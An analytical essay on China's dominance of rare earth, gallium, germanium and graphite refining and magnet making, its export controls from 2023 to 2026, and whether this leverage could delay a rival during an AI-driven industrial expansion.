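# Control of mineral refining and magnet production as leverage in an industrial race

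## Why refining and magnets matter in an industrial race

China refines most of the world's rare earths, gallium and graphite, and much of the world's germanium. It also makes more than 90% of the strongest permanent magnets. Manufacturers put these materials into electric motors, chips, optical fibre and batteries, often in very small amounts. Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted exports of all of them, and other governments have started paying for refineries and magnet plants of their own.

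Control of mineral refining and magnet production has so far mostly worried carmakers and trade negotiators. It would become a larger worry if AI set off very fast industrial growth. If one country had the better AI and another refined the materials that go into robots, chip plants and power equipment, the refiner might be able to slow its rival down. In practice, the refiner is China and the rival is the United States with its allies. This leverage would matter little in a race confined to software, because copying a program doesn't require refined minerals such as dysprosium. But a country that wants to turn a lead in software into factories needs motors, and most of the best motors need magnets.

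### The materials and what they are for

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Despite their name, they are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to be worth mining are uncommon, and the metals come out of the ground mixed together. In its April 2026 report on rare earths, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put permanent magnets at around 95% of rare earth consumption by value. The most important type is the neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnet, the strongest in mass production. Engineers can use it to build a smaller and lighter motor for the same power, which is why the makers of electric cars, wind turbines and robots pay for it.

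Most of the rare earth in an NdFeB magnet is neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths that the trade sells together as NdPr. A plain NdFeB magnet weakens as it warms, so magnet makers add small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium to keep it strong inside a hot motor. China's clay deposits, a main source of the heavy elements, hold them only loosely, and the exploration geologist Tony Mariano told S&P Global that this makes them quite easy to process compared with hard rock. The clays also contain less uranium and thorium, the radioactive elements that complicate rare earth mining elsewhere.

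In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. The list, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, includes the heavy elements dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium or praseodymium. A motor manufacturer with enough neodymium could therefore still run short of magnets. A year later the two heavy elements cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook.

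Gallium is a metal that chipmakers combine with arsenic or nitrogen to make radio chips, lasers and other devices for which silicon is poorly suited. Refiners get most of it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), an annual US Geological Survey commodity summary, reports that bauxite contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, which is too little to justify opening a mine for gallium alone.

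Germanium goes into the cores of optical fibres, the lenses of thermal cameras and the solar cells of satellites. It too is a by-product, mainly of zinc smelting, though some comes from coal residues. S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026) puts world demand in 2025 at only about 343 tonnes.

Graphite, a form of carbon, is the usual material for the negative electrode of a lithium-ion battery. The Geological Survey's *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026) lists steelmaking, brake linings and lubricants among graphite's other uses. Companies can mine graphite or make it synthetically, and the two kinds compete for the battery market.

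### From mine to magnet

Making a rare earth magnet takes seven steps.

1. Miners dig out the ore or, in the case of clays, wash the rare earths out of the ground with chemicals.
2. Mills crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths.
3. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and removes impurities, which leaves a mixture of all the rare earths in the deposit.
4. A separation plant splits the mixture into individual oxides, usually by solvent extraction.
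5. Electrolysis cells turn the oxide into metal, a step the trade calls metallisation.
6. Furnaces melt the metal together with iron and boron, and mills grind the resulting alloy to powder.
7. Magnet makers press the powder in a magnetic field and sinter it, which means heating it until the grains fuse.

Refining covers the steps that turn concentrate into pure oxide or metal, including separation. A country with a mine but no refinery has to sell its concentrate to someone who has one, and the obvious buyer is in China. New mines alone could therefore shift the dependence further along the chain without reducing it, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a note from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

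### How much of each stage China holds

The most recent figure for rare earth refining comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), released with its annual outlook in July.

| Stage | China's share of world output | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
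| Rare earths, refining | 85% | 2025 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | about 50% | 2005 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Gallium, primary low-purity metal | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium, primary metal | 91% | 2025 | S&P Global |
| Natural graphite, mining | 82% | 2025 | Stewart |
| Battery-grade graphite, refining | 94% | 2025 | BOFIT, from the IEA outlook |

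China's share of rare earth refining has fallen modestly. New projects in the United States and Malaysia raised refining output, and the IEA projects that China's share will drop to 70% by 2035 if planned projects start on schedule, which is far from certain. The outlook's figures for the current share are slightly inconsistent. One passage on strategic materials lists rare earths with gallium, graphite and manganese as materials for which China supplies over 90%. That figure looks older, since the 85% figure comes with a date and an explanation, and BOFIT, using the same outlook, gives 84% for the magnet elements.

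The rise in magnets is more striking. Twenty years ago other countries made about half of the world's sintered magnets, but they have since lost that industry. This history may suggest that they could rebuild it, but it may equally show how hard it is to keep a magnet industry when competing with a cheaper producer that also controls the previous step in production.

The germanium figure is the least reliable in the table. It covers only newly refined metal, so it excludes the oxide that Canada produces and about 39 tonnes of recycled metal a year. In *Germanium*, the Geological Survey's summary for that metal, Tolcin (2026) calls China the leading producer but gives no share, because few producers publish their output and the available estimates are hard to verify. For graphite, the tonnages in Stewart's own table give a share nearer 80% than 82%, which makes no difference here. More importantly,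 China's shares of mining and refining are diverging. According to BOFIT, the IEA expects China to mine only about 53% of natural graphite by 2035 but still refine more than 90% of the battery-grade material.

A large share of world output gives a country leverage only if users cannot quickly replace the supplier or find a way round it. In gallium, Schnebele estimates that China produced 900 tonnes of primary metal in 2025, while Japan and Russia together produced 9 tonnes. Schnebele also estimates that plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine have unused capacity for about 100 tonnes a year. American companies reported consuming 19 tonnes. If part of that unused capacity could restart within a year, China's 99% share would give it leverage for roughly a year.

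For rare earths, the world share is less informative than how much of the demand outside China could be met without Chinese supply. The IEA estimates that in 2035, existing plants outside China, with their planned expansions, could meet about half of that demand for mined material, a quarter for refined material and well under a fifth for magnets.

### Why a race in output might follow a race in software

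Takeoff is the usual word for a period in which AI capability, and then its effects on the economy, grow much faster than before. Most writing about it concerns software. In what people call an intelligence explosion, AI that does AI research produces better AI, which does the research faster, and so on. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that a second loop could follow in the physical economy once robot factories can build more and better robot factories. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They divide this industrial explosion into three stages.

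The first is AI-directed human labour. AI systems monitor workers through phones and other sensors, advise them minute by minute and reorganise whole factories, while people who have lost desk jobs move into manual work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it and the extra workers would double it again, for a combined rise that they round to tenfold. This requires far more material, though no new kind of robot. If the mix of products stayed the same, ten times the output would need something like ten times the magnets.

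In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories take over. Machines gradually replace human hands until they can do every job in the economy, including making more machines. The whole network of factories reproduces itself, rather than any single robot, with each plant making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Growth then depends on the doubling time of the robot population, which the essay tentatively puts at around a year at first. To reproduce itself, the network needs its own refineries and magnet plants, or it must buy refined minerals and magnets from a country that has them.

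The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures and multiply quickly because small things are faster to build. By then, a shortage of dysprosium is unlikely to be the main constraint on production. Any leverage from refining therefore has to come earlier, while factories still make motors roughly as they do now.

Forethought expects all this to begin later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Mental work is easier to automate than physical work because the tasks in a field like AI research are less varied, there are far more records of how people do them, and the work all happens on a computer. AI systems are also easier to copy than robots. A developer that has trained a powerful system can run millions of copies at once, while a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to build its first few million.

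That lag makes a separate race possible. If the machines take years to build, a country that is behind in AI but ahead in factories and materials can use those years to catch up, trade or obstruct before the leader in AI turns better software into physical power. In Forethought's view, a nation that led in AI and robotics through a fast industrial explosion could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else. The new factories would also supply more chips and electricity for AI, so a lead in output would in turn help a country improve its software.

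Materials hardly appear in Forethought's argument. Forethought ignores resource constraints "for simplicity" when it considers growth rates, and expects energy, not raw materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the first few doublings, when ore is plentiful but most of the refineries are in one country. Forethought does acknowledge that a type of physical capital whose costs fall more slowly than the rest could hold back everything else, and separation plants are a plausible candidate.

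### Delaying a rival and winning concessions from it

Leverage from refining could mean either of two things, and a good deal turns on which.

A country that controls refining can delay a rival's buildout of robots, chip plants and energy equipment through a sustained cutoff of shipments. The rival's factories use up their stocks and then wait until somebody finds another source, a substitute or a smuggler. Once the rival has its own supply, withholding shipments no longer gives the refining country leverage. A two-year delay might be tolerable in an ordinary economy, but where output doubles every year, it would leave the rival with a quarter of the output it would otherwise have had. The effect also depends on which factories run short. A cutoff that idles car plants need not delay a robot programme if the government can direct the remaining magnets to robot makers.

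To win a concession, by contrast, the refiner offers to keep shipping in return for something it wants from its rival, perhaps a lower tariff or permission to buy advanced chips. It would rather sell than not. The rival compares the damage it would suffer over the coming months with what it would lose by giving way, and a shortage it could fix in two years may be enough to make it give way this week. The rival need not lose any time in the race for this to work.

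China's conduct over rare earths in 2025 looks more like bargaining. According to the IEA, exports of the controlled elements and of magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or shut plants for a time. Then China granted licences and volumes recovered. In October it announced much broader controls, and in November it suspended them for a year. This is decent evidence that a cutoff hurts quickly. But China let the trade resume before anyone could learn how long foreign manufacturers would have taken to manage without Chinese supplies, so we can infer little about whether a cutoff would cause much delay.

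The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is the value of the downstream goods, especially cars, whose production a cutoff could stop. The figure helps in judging how much a frightened government might concede to keep its factories open next year, but not how far behind its country would be after five years of building replacements.

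Concessions can still change the course of a race. If China obtained advanced chips in exchange for magnets, the gap in AI would narrow even if no American factory had stopped production. But threats also weaken the leverage of the country that makes them, because they prompt customers to look for other suppliers. Public finance commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, according to the IEA. If China uses its leverage over tariffs and chip rules now, it may not be able to use it to delay rivals if an industrial explosion comes later.

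## China's export restrictions since 2023 and what they did

China has gradually made more use of its position in refining. In July 2023 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) told exporters of two minor metals to apply for licences. By October 2025 it was claiming the right to decide whether a German factory could sell a magnet to an American one. BOFIT counts three times as many restricted groups of goods in April 2025 as in December 2023, and puts exports of restricted products at more than $11 billion in 2025.

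Most of the rules require exporters to get a licence from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) before shipping goods abroad, and these licensing rules caused most of the damage. Outright bans are rarer, and the best-known one has been suspended since November 2025.

### Licences for gallium, germanium and graphite

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that exporting gallium or germanium would require a licence from 1 August. *商务部 海关总署公告2023年第23号* (2023) covers eight gallium items and six germanium items, from the raw metals to gallium arsenide wafers and germanium tetrachloride, which optical fibre makers buy. Exporters apply through the provincial commerce department and submit the sales contract, a technical description or test report, proof of who will use the material and for what, and a profile of the importer and the end user. MOFCOM decides most cases, alone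 or with other ministries, but exports with a major bearing on national security go to the State Council, China's cabinet.

The rule applies to every destination and sets no quota. Under such a rule, a ministry can hold back supply without announcing it, either by working slowly or by approving one customer and refusing another. It also learns from the paperwork which foreign firms buy gallium and what they do with it, which would help a government that later wanted to cut off some users and spare others.

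China announced new graphite export controls on 20 October 2023 and required licences from 1 December. Exporters must renew them every six months, according to the IEA's *Announcement on the Optimisation and Adjustment of Temporary Export Control Measures* (2024). The change was smaller than it looked. Hogan Lovells' *China updates its export curbs on graphite items* explains that the three most sensitive grades were already under temporary controls, which the commerce ministry now made formal. The ministry approved several applications within two weeks of the start date, according to the state-run Global Times' *China approves graphite exports under optimized control measures* (2023). The rule therefore does not look like an attempt to cut off any buyer.

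MOFCOM justified its 2023 export rules on national security grounds, but their timing suggests a different purpose. The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes noted that the gallium and germanium rule came shortly after the Netherlands announced new limits on exports of chipmaking machines, and that the graphite rule came days after the United States tightened its chip controls. A government that wanted to show chip exporters that it also had something to withhold would probably have acted at about these times.

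### The ban on exporting know-how

On 21 December 2023 MOFCOM and the science ministry published a new catalogue of technologies that Chinese firms may not export, or may export only with permission. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2023年第57号* (2023) covers technologies as varied as the process for making Xuan paper, which calligraphers use, and the key acupuncture points for brain surgery. Item 083201J bans the export of technology for separating rare earths by extraction, for producing rare earth metals and alloys, and for making samarium-cobalt, neodymium-iron-boron and cerium magnets. The ban covers nearly every step between dissolved ore and finished magnet.

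The catalogue also lists restricted technologies, which firms need permission to export. These include the leaching process for China's rare earth clays, the formulas of the solvents that separation plants use, and one method of recovering gallium from the liquor in an alumina refinery.

*China Bans Export of Rare-Earth Processing Technologies* (Caixin, 2023), a Bloomberg report, predicted that the ban could make it harder for Western countries to secure supplies. Digitimes predicted that it wouldn't directly affect shipments of rare earth products but would obstruct attempts to build the industry outside China.

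The technology ban works quite differently from the licences. If MOFCOM withholds gallium, a chipmaker is affected from the time its stock runs out until it finds gallium elsewhere. Withholding separation know-how doesn't interrupt production at factories abroad, but it may prolong the search for an alternative supplier. Of the 2023 measures, the ban could delay a rival the most. It is also of little use in bargaining, because suspending it would give a foreign government nothing it could use right away.

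### The ban on exports to the United States

The restrictions named no country until 3 December 2024, when *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) was published and took effect. The United States had announced new controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China the day before. The notice prohibits exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also bars exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony (a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition) and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and orders stricter checks on graphite.

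The second clause applies only "in principle", so officials can make exceptions. The notice also covers resale, making anyone in any country who passes such Chinese goods to an American buyer liable under Chinese law. MOFCOM can't easily prosecute a metals trader in Europe, but it can refuse licences to that trader's Chinese supplier. For gallium, at least, this threat has to deter almost all resale to matter, because American companies use so little that a few truckloads through a third country would undo the ban.

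### Seven rare earths and their magnets

The measure that stopped factories was milder on paper. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, issued on 4 April 2025, requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, whether as metal, alloy, oxide or other compound. It also covers sputtering targets, the solid material from which chipmakers deposit thin films. It does not ban exports or single out any country.

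The announcement's important entries for motors cover samarium-cobalt magnets and any NdFeB magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium, in finished form or as powder. NdFeB magnets without either element need no licence.

Two details made the rule harsher than those of 2023. It took effect on the day MOFCOM issued it, whereas gallium buyers had four weeks to stock up and graphite buyers had six. It also gave customs officers a reason to hold goods that needed no licence. Exporters must declare whether their goods are on the list, and if an officer doubts the declaration, the shipment stays in port until the exporter answers the query. Because a magnet with 2% dysprosium looks the same as one with none, some magnets that needed no licence were probably held too.

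### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published six notices. CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) lists their numbers and the subjects of the first four, which include superhard materials, lithium batteries, synthetic graphite for battery electrodes, and equipment. No. 61 covered goods made outside China, and No. 62 covered rare earth technology.

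The battery rules extended the controls to a second industry. The IEA estimates that a complete halt to trade in battery-grade graphite would put over $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk. This is less than a twentieth of its estimate for rare earths.

MOFCOM's equipment notice, *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025), lists extraction tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres, roasting kilns 20 to 80 metres long, and even stirrer motors with an output of 5.5 to 37 kilowatts. The officials who drafted it evidently knew what a new separation plant would have to buy. Together with the 2023 technology ban, the notice would leave a foreign refiner to develop the process and find the machinery without Chinese help.

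Another notice added five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. According to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), many magnet makers had been changing their recipes since April to use holmium in place of the elements that now needed a licence. The new list, in MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (2025), includes permanent magnets that contain holmium. MOFCOM had thus moved to close this partial workaround within six months of the April rule.

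### How the rule on foreign-made goods would work

Notice 61 is the most ambitious of the six. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a MOFCOM licence to export certain goods from its own country to any country other than China. The goods fall into two lists. One consists of raw materials, mainly metals and alloys of the seven April elements plus the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. The other consists of products: samarium-cobalt magnets, NdFeB magnets with dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules containing such magnets, and sputtering targets. A company could need a licence on any of these grounds:

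- **Content.** It made a listed product abroad, and Chinese raw materials from the list account for 0.1% or more of the product's value.
- **Technology.** It made a listed material or product abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separation, metal production, magnet making or recycling.
- **Origin.** The listed item came from China in the first place, and the company is re-exporting it.

A German firm that makes a $10 magnet with Chinese dysprosium needs Beijing's permission to ship it to Ohio if the dysprosium is worth at least one cent, or 0.1 percent of the magnet's value. For a $200 motor built around such magnets, the threshold is 20 cents. Few magnets with Chinese dysprosium would fall below the 0.1 percent threshold.

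The scope of the technology ground is somewhat uncertain. In the English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it applies only to goods that also use Chinese rare earths. *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, treats the use of Chinese technology as enough by itself, as does the IEA. The difference matters a great deal to new suppliers. On the broad reading, a refinery in Australia that processed Australian ore with a Chinese separation process would need a licence from MOFCOM to sell its dysprosium to Japan, so building the refinery would not have ended the dependence on China.

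MOFCOM would in principle refuse some applications, including those for exports to foreign military users, to companies on China's export control list or watch list, and to any subsidiary in which such a company holds at least half the shares. The notice calls for case-by-case review of applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the equipment and materials for making these chips, or AI research with potential military uses. This would leave MOFCOM free to approve or refuse each application, so it could reconsider magnet exports to a chip-equipment maker whenever talks with Washington went badly.

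To track controlled Chinese rare earths, each seller along the supply chain would have to give its buyer a signed declaration of how much of the product's value came from them.

The design of the Chinese rules resembles that of American export controls. The United States has long required licences for foreign-made goods with more than a certain share of controlled American content, usually 25% by value. Lawyers call this a de minimis rule, and Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) uses the same term for the Chinese threshold. The technology-based licence requirement resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or equipment. The United States used that rule to stop Taiwanese factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It had also adopted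 its own 50% ownership test at the end of September 2025, less than two weeks before China did. The 14-nanometre threshold is close to the one the United States set in 2022 when it restricted equipment for Chinese chip plants.

The Chinese rule is stricter in one respect than the American rule it copies. Its threshold is 0.1% rather than 25%, although the American threshold is zero for a few sensitive goods. Jones Day describes the notice as MOFCOM's first detailed interpretation of its power to control exports from other countries. In its December 2024 notice, China had already threatened foreigners who passed on Chinese goods. Notice 61 would extend the controls to goods that foreigners had made themselves.

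It is uncertain whether foreign companies would obey. Similar American rules work because a chipmaker that loses access to American equipment can't easily carry on. MOFCOM would have to rely on magnet makers' fear of losing their Chinese raw material. That fear is reasonable as long as China refines most of the world's dysprosium, but it would fade as other refineries opened. This has not been tested, because MOFCOM suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, before the content and technology grounds were due to start on 1 December.

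### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The suspension followed a summit in South Korea where Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed a truce, and the United States eased some of its own measures in return. The suspension covered all six October notices and was to last until 10 November 2026. Two days after it took effect, MOFCOM also suspended the clause barring exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

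Both pauses have since been extended, but only by two months. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the first to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The pause on China's ban on exports to the United States now runs to 27 January. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese academy for trade studies, called the extension of this second pause a sign of goodwill and flexibility. An American buyer of gallium might see it differently, since it is hard to plan around a supplier that can stop deliveries in eight weeks.

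| Date of notice | What it restricts | Destinations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Gallium and germanium (licence) | All | In force |
| 20 October 2023 | Certain graphite (licence) | All | In force |
| 21 December 2023 | Rare earth separation, metal and magnet technology (ban) | All | In force |
| 3 December 2024, first clause | Dual-use items for military users (ban) | United States | In force |
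| 3 December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials (ban); graphite (stricter checks) | United States | On hold to 27 January 2027 |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets (licence) | All | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, equipment, technology, battery materials, foreign-made goods | All | On hold to 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore left in place the licensing rule that had stopped the factories. Carmakers in Germany or Michigan still depend on a licence to get Chinese magnets containing dysprosium, as they did in April 2025. American chipmakers can buy Chinese gallium again, but their suppliers must first apply for a licence under the 2023 rule.

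China kept adding restrictions on particular countries and companies during the truce. It tightened its controls against Japan in January 2026. In February, Global Times reported, MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on its watch list because it could not verify who was using their dual-use imports or for what. MOFCOM also added other entities to its export control list, and defended the measures as a way to curb Japan's "remilitarization".

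In June, China added ten American companies to its control list, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods. BOFIT names two of them, both of which might one day replace Chinese suppliers: MP Materials, which operates the only rare earth mine in the United States, and the processor USA Rare Earth. MP Materials had opened a magnet plant the year before, and making heat-resistant magnets requires dysprosium or terbium.

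### What happened to trade, factories and prices

China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, an average of about 4,800 tonnes a month, according to the IEA. Exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, which left carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere short of magnets.

The rule was less than two months old at the end of May, so the factories that had stopped by then can't have had much more than a few weeks' supply in the pipeline. They stopped because the magnets hadn't arrived, not because of the price. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car, which no carmaker would close a plant to avoid.

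The extent of the damage is less clear, because the IEA does not name the plants or report how long they stopped or how many cars were lost. Its description would fit either a one-week closure of a single assembly line or a two-month shutdown of an entire carmaker.

The episode was also much less precise than the later lists of companies. China's dispute was mainly with the United States, yet European factories ran short as well. One reason is that a worldwide licensing rule makes every foreign customer wait for approval, including those the government does not want to hurt. Another is that magnets are also shipped inside other products. If MOFCOM had supplied Europe freely and cut off the United States, European firms could have exported motors containing the magnets to American buyers. Notice 61, under which sellers pass declarations to buyers, looks like an attempt to solve this problem.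 If it worked, China could supply a German carmaker while refusing a German company that supplies an American robot maker.

Prices outside China stayed above Chinese levels after shipments resumed. During 2025, European prices for the restricted rare earths rose to as much as six times those in China. In the spring of 2026, after months of truce, dysprosium and terbium still cost five times as much outside China as inside it. The IEA also found a fivefold gap for gallium and an almost threefold gap for germanium.

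When these gallium and germanium prices were recorded, China had already suspended its December 2024 ban on exports to the United States, and the ban had never applied to Europe. European buyers were still subject to the 2023 licensing rule. In an open market, traders would buy gallium in China and sell it in Europe until the two prices nearly met. A gap of five to one means that traders couldn't get enough licences or didn't trust the supply to last. Strong demand was already raising the prices of minor metals and may have contributed, but demand alone would have raised the Chinese price too.

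A lasting price gap also gives an advantage to manufacturers inside China, who buy dysprosium for a fifth of what their European competitors pay. The difference is small for a finished car or robot but large for a magnet, because rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost. So licensing can hold back the foreign magnet industry even in months when every applicant gets a licence.

The direct cost to China is modest. All the products it restricts brought in about $11 billion in 2025, and it kept selling most of them. A government could maintain partial restrictions like these for years without losing much export income, but a complete cutoff would invite retaliation and drive its customers permanently to other suppliers.

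This evidence doesn't show how much a long cutoff would delay anyone. In two months a factory can use up its stock, press its supplier for more and perhaps redesign a part. That is too little time for the factory or its government to build a separation plant, or to find out whether engineers would do without dysprosium if they had to. China's interruption of shipments to Japan in 2010 was also too short to answer these questions. The switch to holmium suggests that some users adapt within months, but holmium is also a rare earth that China controls, so the users who switched gained time but still depended on China.

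Gallium has the longest record. By the spring of 2026, exporters had needed licences for more than two and a half years, and buyers in Europe were paying far more than the Chinese price. Yet spare capacity at plants outside China was still unused in 2025, which is evidence against the idea that high prices quickly bring old capacity back. But anyone who restarted a plant risked a price collapse if MOFCOM approved more licences. A total and lasting cutoff would remove that risk, and might bring the idle plants back sooner than licensing would.

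## Three views of how much the leverage is worth

China stopped some foreign factories within weeks in 2025 by cutting off supplies, and could probably do so again. People disagree about how much this leverage is worth. Some think a longer cutoff would set a rival's industry back by years, which could decide who leads in a fast race. Others think buyers would find other supplies, and that China loses some of its leverage each time it uses it. A third group thinks a long cutoff is unlikely because China can get more by threatening one.

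Most of these people write about tariffs, cars and missiles, and few have explosive growth in mind. The writers who expect an industrial explosion say little about magnets. The case for each position therefore has to combine premises from writers who haven't responded to one another.

### A cutoff would slow the rival

The research firm Rhodium Group says in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) that China has enough control over supply chains to "throttle US physical AI deployment", where physical AI means AI that runs robots, vehicles and other machines. Rhodium thinks American policymakers pay too much attention to chips, data centres and AI models, where the United States and its allies lead, and too little to the underlying materials and parts. It considers China the only country with a credible path to making nearly every kind of digital technology by itself, from minerals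 to finished devices.

Rhodium doesn't discuss an industrial explosion. Combined with the work of people who do, its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Robots, chip plants and power equipment need materials that China refines, and manufacturers can't leave them out.
2. If China stops selling, a rival's output of these machines can grow no faster than refining and magnet making outside China.
3. New refineries and magnet plants take years, and China can make them take longer.
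4. Output compounds in an industrial explosion, so even a fairly short delay leaves a large gap.
5. China could keep building in the meantime.
6. A large enough lead in output brings military power, even to a country with worse AI.

Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that if China tightens its controls, robot production elsewhere will grow only as fast as mining and processing elsewhere. Under the more modest forecasts of robot production, he expects the world's supply of heavy rare earths to meet world demand, but a country that China has cut off can't draw on that world supply. Under the most aggressive forecasts, he thinks China itself would struggle to meet demand with its existing plants. If so, China couldn't simply expand production quickly while its rival waited.

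Rhodium bases its timeline for replacing China on an IEA estimate that rare earth mining projects outside China take about eight years on average. It concludes that China will keep substantial leverage through the end of the decade even if diversification goes very well. Mines are probably the slowest part of the chain, so eight years is too pessimistic for a country that already has ore.

However, China can obstruct alternative suppliers. In June 2026, five weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, it put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its control list. These companies are the largest recipients of U.S. federal investment in rare earth independence. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts their funding at $550 million and $1.6 billion, respectively. If China only wanted a better tariff deal, it would have had less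 reason to target the firms most likely to end its customers' dependence.

Signing a contract with another supplier isn't enough either. General Motors started looking for other suppliers earlier than most carmakers and was still exposed when the licences came in. In 2023 it agreed to buy magnets from a plant that a German company planned to build in the United States. In 2025 a ship carrying Chinese magnets to General Motors had to turn round in mid-voyage, according to a rare earth executive cited in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, Henry Sanderson's 2026 paper for the British defence institute RUSI.

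Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the case for compounding in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He estimates that once it exists, a fully automated economy could double its output about every year.

How much a delay reduces a country's output depends on that pace. If output doubles every T years, a delay of d years leaves a country with 2^(−d/T) times the output it would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of one year, a six-month delay reduces output by 29%. But Binder doesn't expect growth to be that fast at the start. He thinks electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time, in which case the reduction is only 8%. So a delay of months could decide who leads if the two countries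 were nearly level, or if growth had already become very fast. Otherwise China would need to hold its rival back for years.

Some people who study takeoff think a country could lose in AI and still win in industry. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such regimes "could lose the race to AGI, but win the race to industrial dominance". They also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, which would be enough for military dominance.

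Such an advantage could come from regulation that lets a country build faster than its rivals. Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots in some places, and notes that if the United States gave up the technology while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Control of minerals would add to this advantage, since a government that can build quickly at home could also slow construction abroad by withholding them.

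China would also start with more of the factories. TIME's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* reports that China has an estimated 70% of the world market for lidar, the laser sensors that many robots use to see. It also reports that robot hardware costs have more than halved as Chinese firms applied lessons from electric cars. A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute doubts that whoever first builds superintelligence will win outright, and warns that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

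That condition may be the weakest part of the argument. Computing power is still a bottleneck for China, and Rhodium reports that American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025. Robots that can replace workers need AI good enough to run them. If China couldn't buy or build enough chips for that AI, it could delay American robot production and still gain little, because its own factories would lack enough capable robots despite having plenty of magnets.

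### The leverage fades as China uses it

In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, shipments of rare earths from China to Japan stalled. China denied imposing an embargo. The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes studied the episode in a 2021 article in the *Review of International Political Economy*. They chose it because it seemed to be the case where economic sanctions were most likely to work, since China dominated production and Japan's manufacturers used a great deal of the material. They concluded that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm.

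Gholz and Hughes argue that the damage from a cutoff depends on three features of the market:

- **The sender's share of supply.** If other producers have a lot of material, the target can buy from them.
- **The target's share of demand.** If the target is a small customer, other buyers can pass it some of what they have. If it is a very large one, they can't spare enough.
- **The target's elasticity.** This is how readily its firms can use less of the material, or something else, when it becomes scarce.

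Gholz and Hughes found plenty of adjustment in Japan. People who expect a cutoff to cause long delays tend to overlook such adjustment because they look only at China's share of supply. For example, Santoku, a rare earth company, had stored a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet making, which it could recycle into new magnets. During the crisis, its customers asked it to build the store up to two years' supply rather than start using it, which suggests that they were more worried about a later shortage than harmed by the present one.

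The episode is only moderately good evidence of what a determined cutoff would do. Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that China may never have fully committed to cutting off supply, and China let trade resume after Japan released the captain. In a BBC interview excerpted by Newswise, Gholz also said that if rare earths ran short, "some things would grind to a halt", because certain uses need them more than others. He was more hopeful about a partial shortage in which users had to set priorities.

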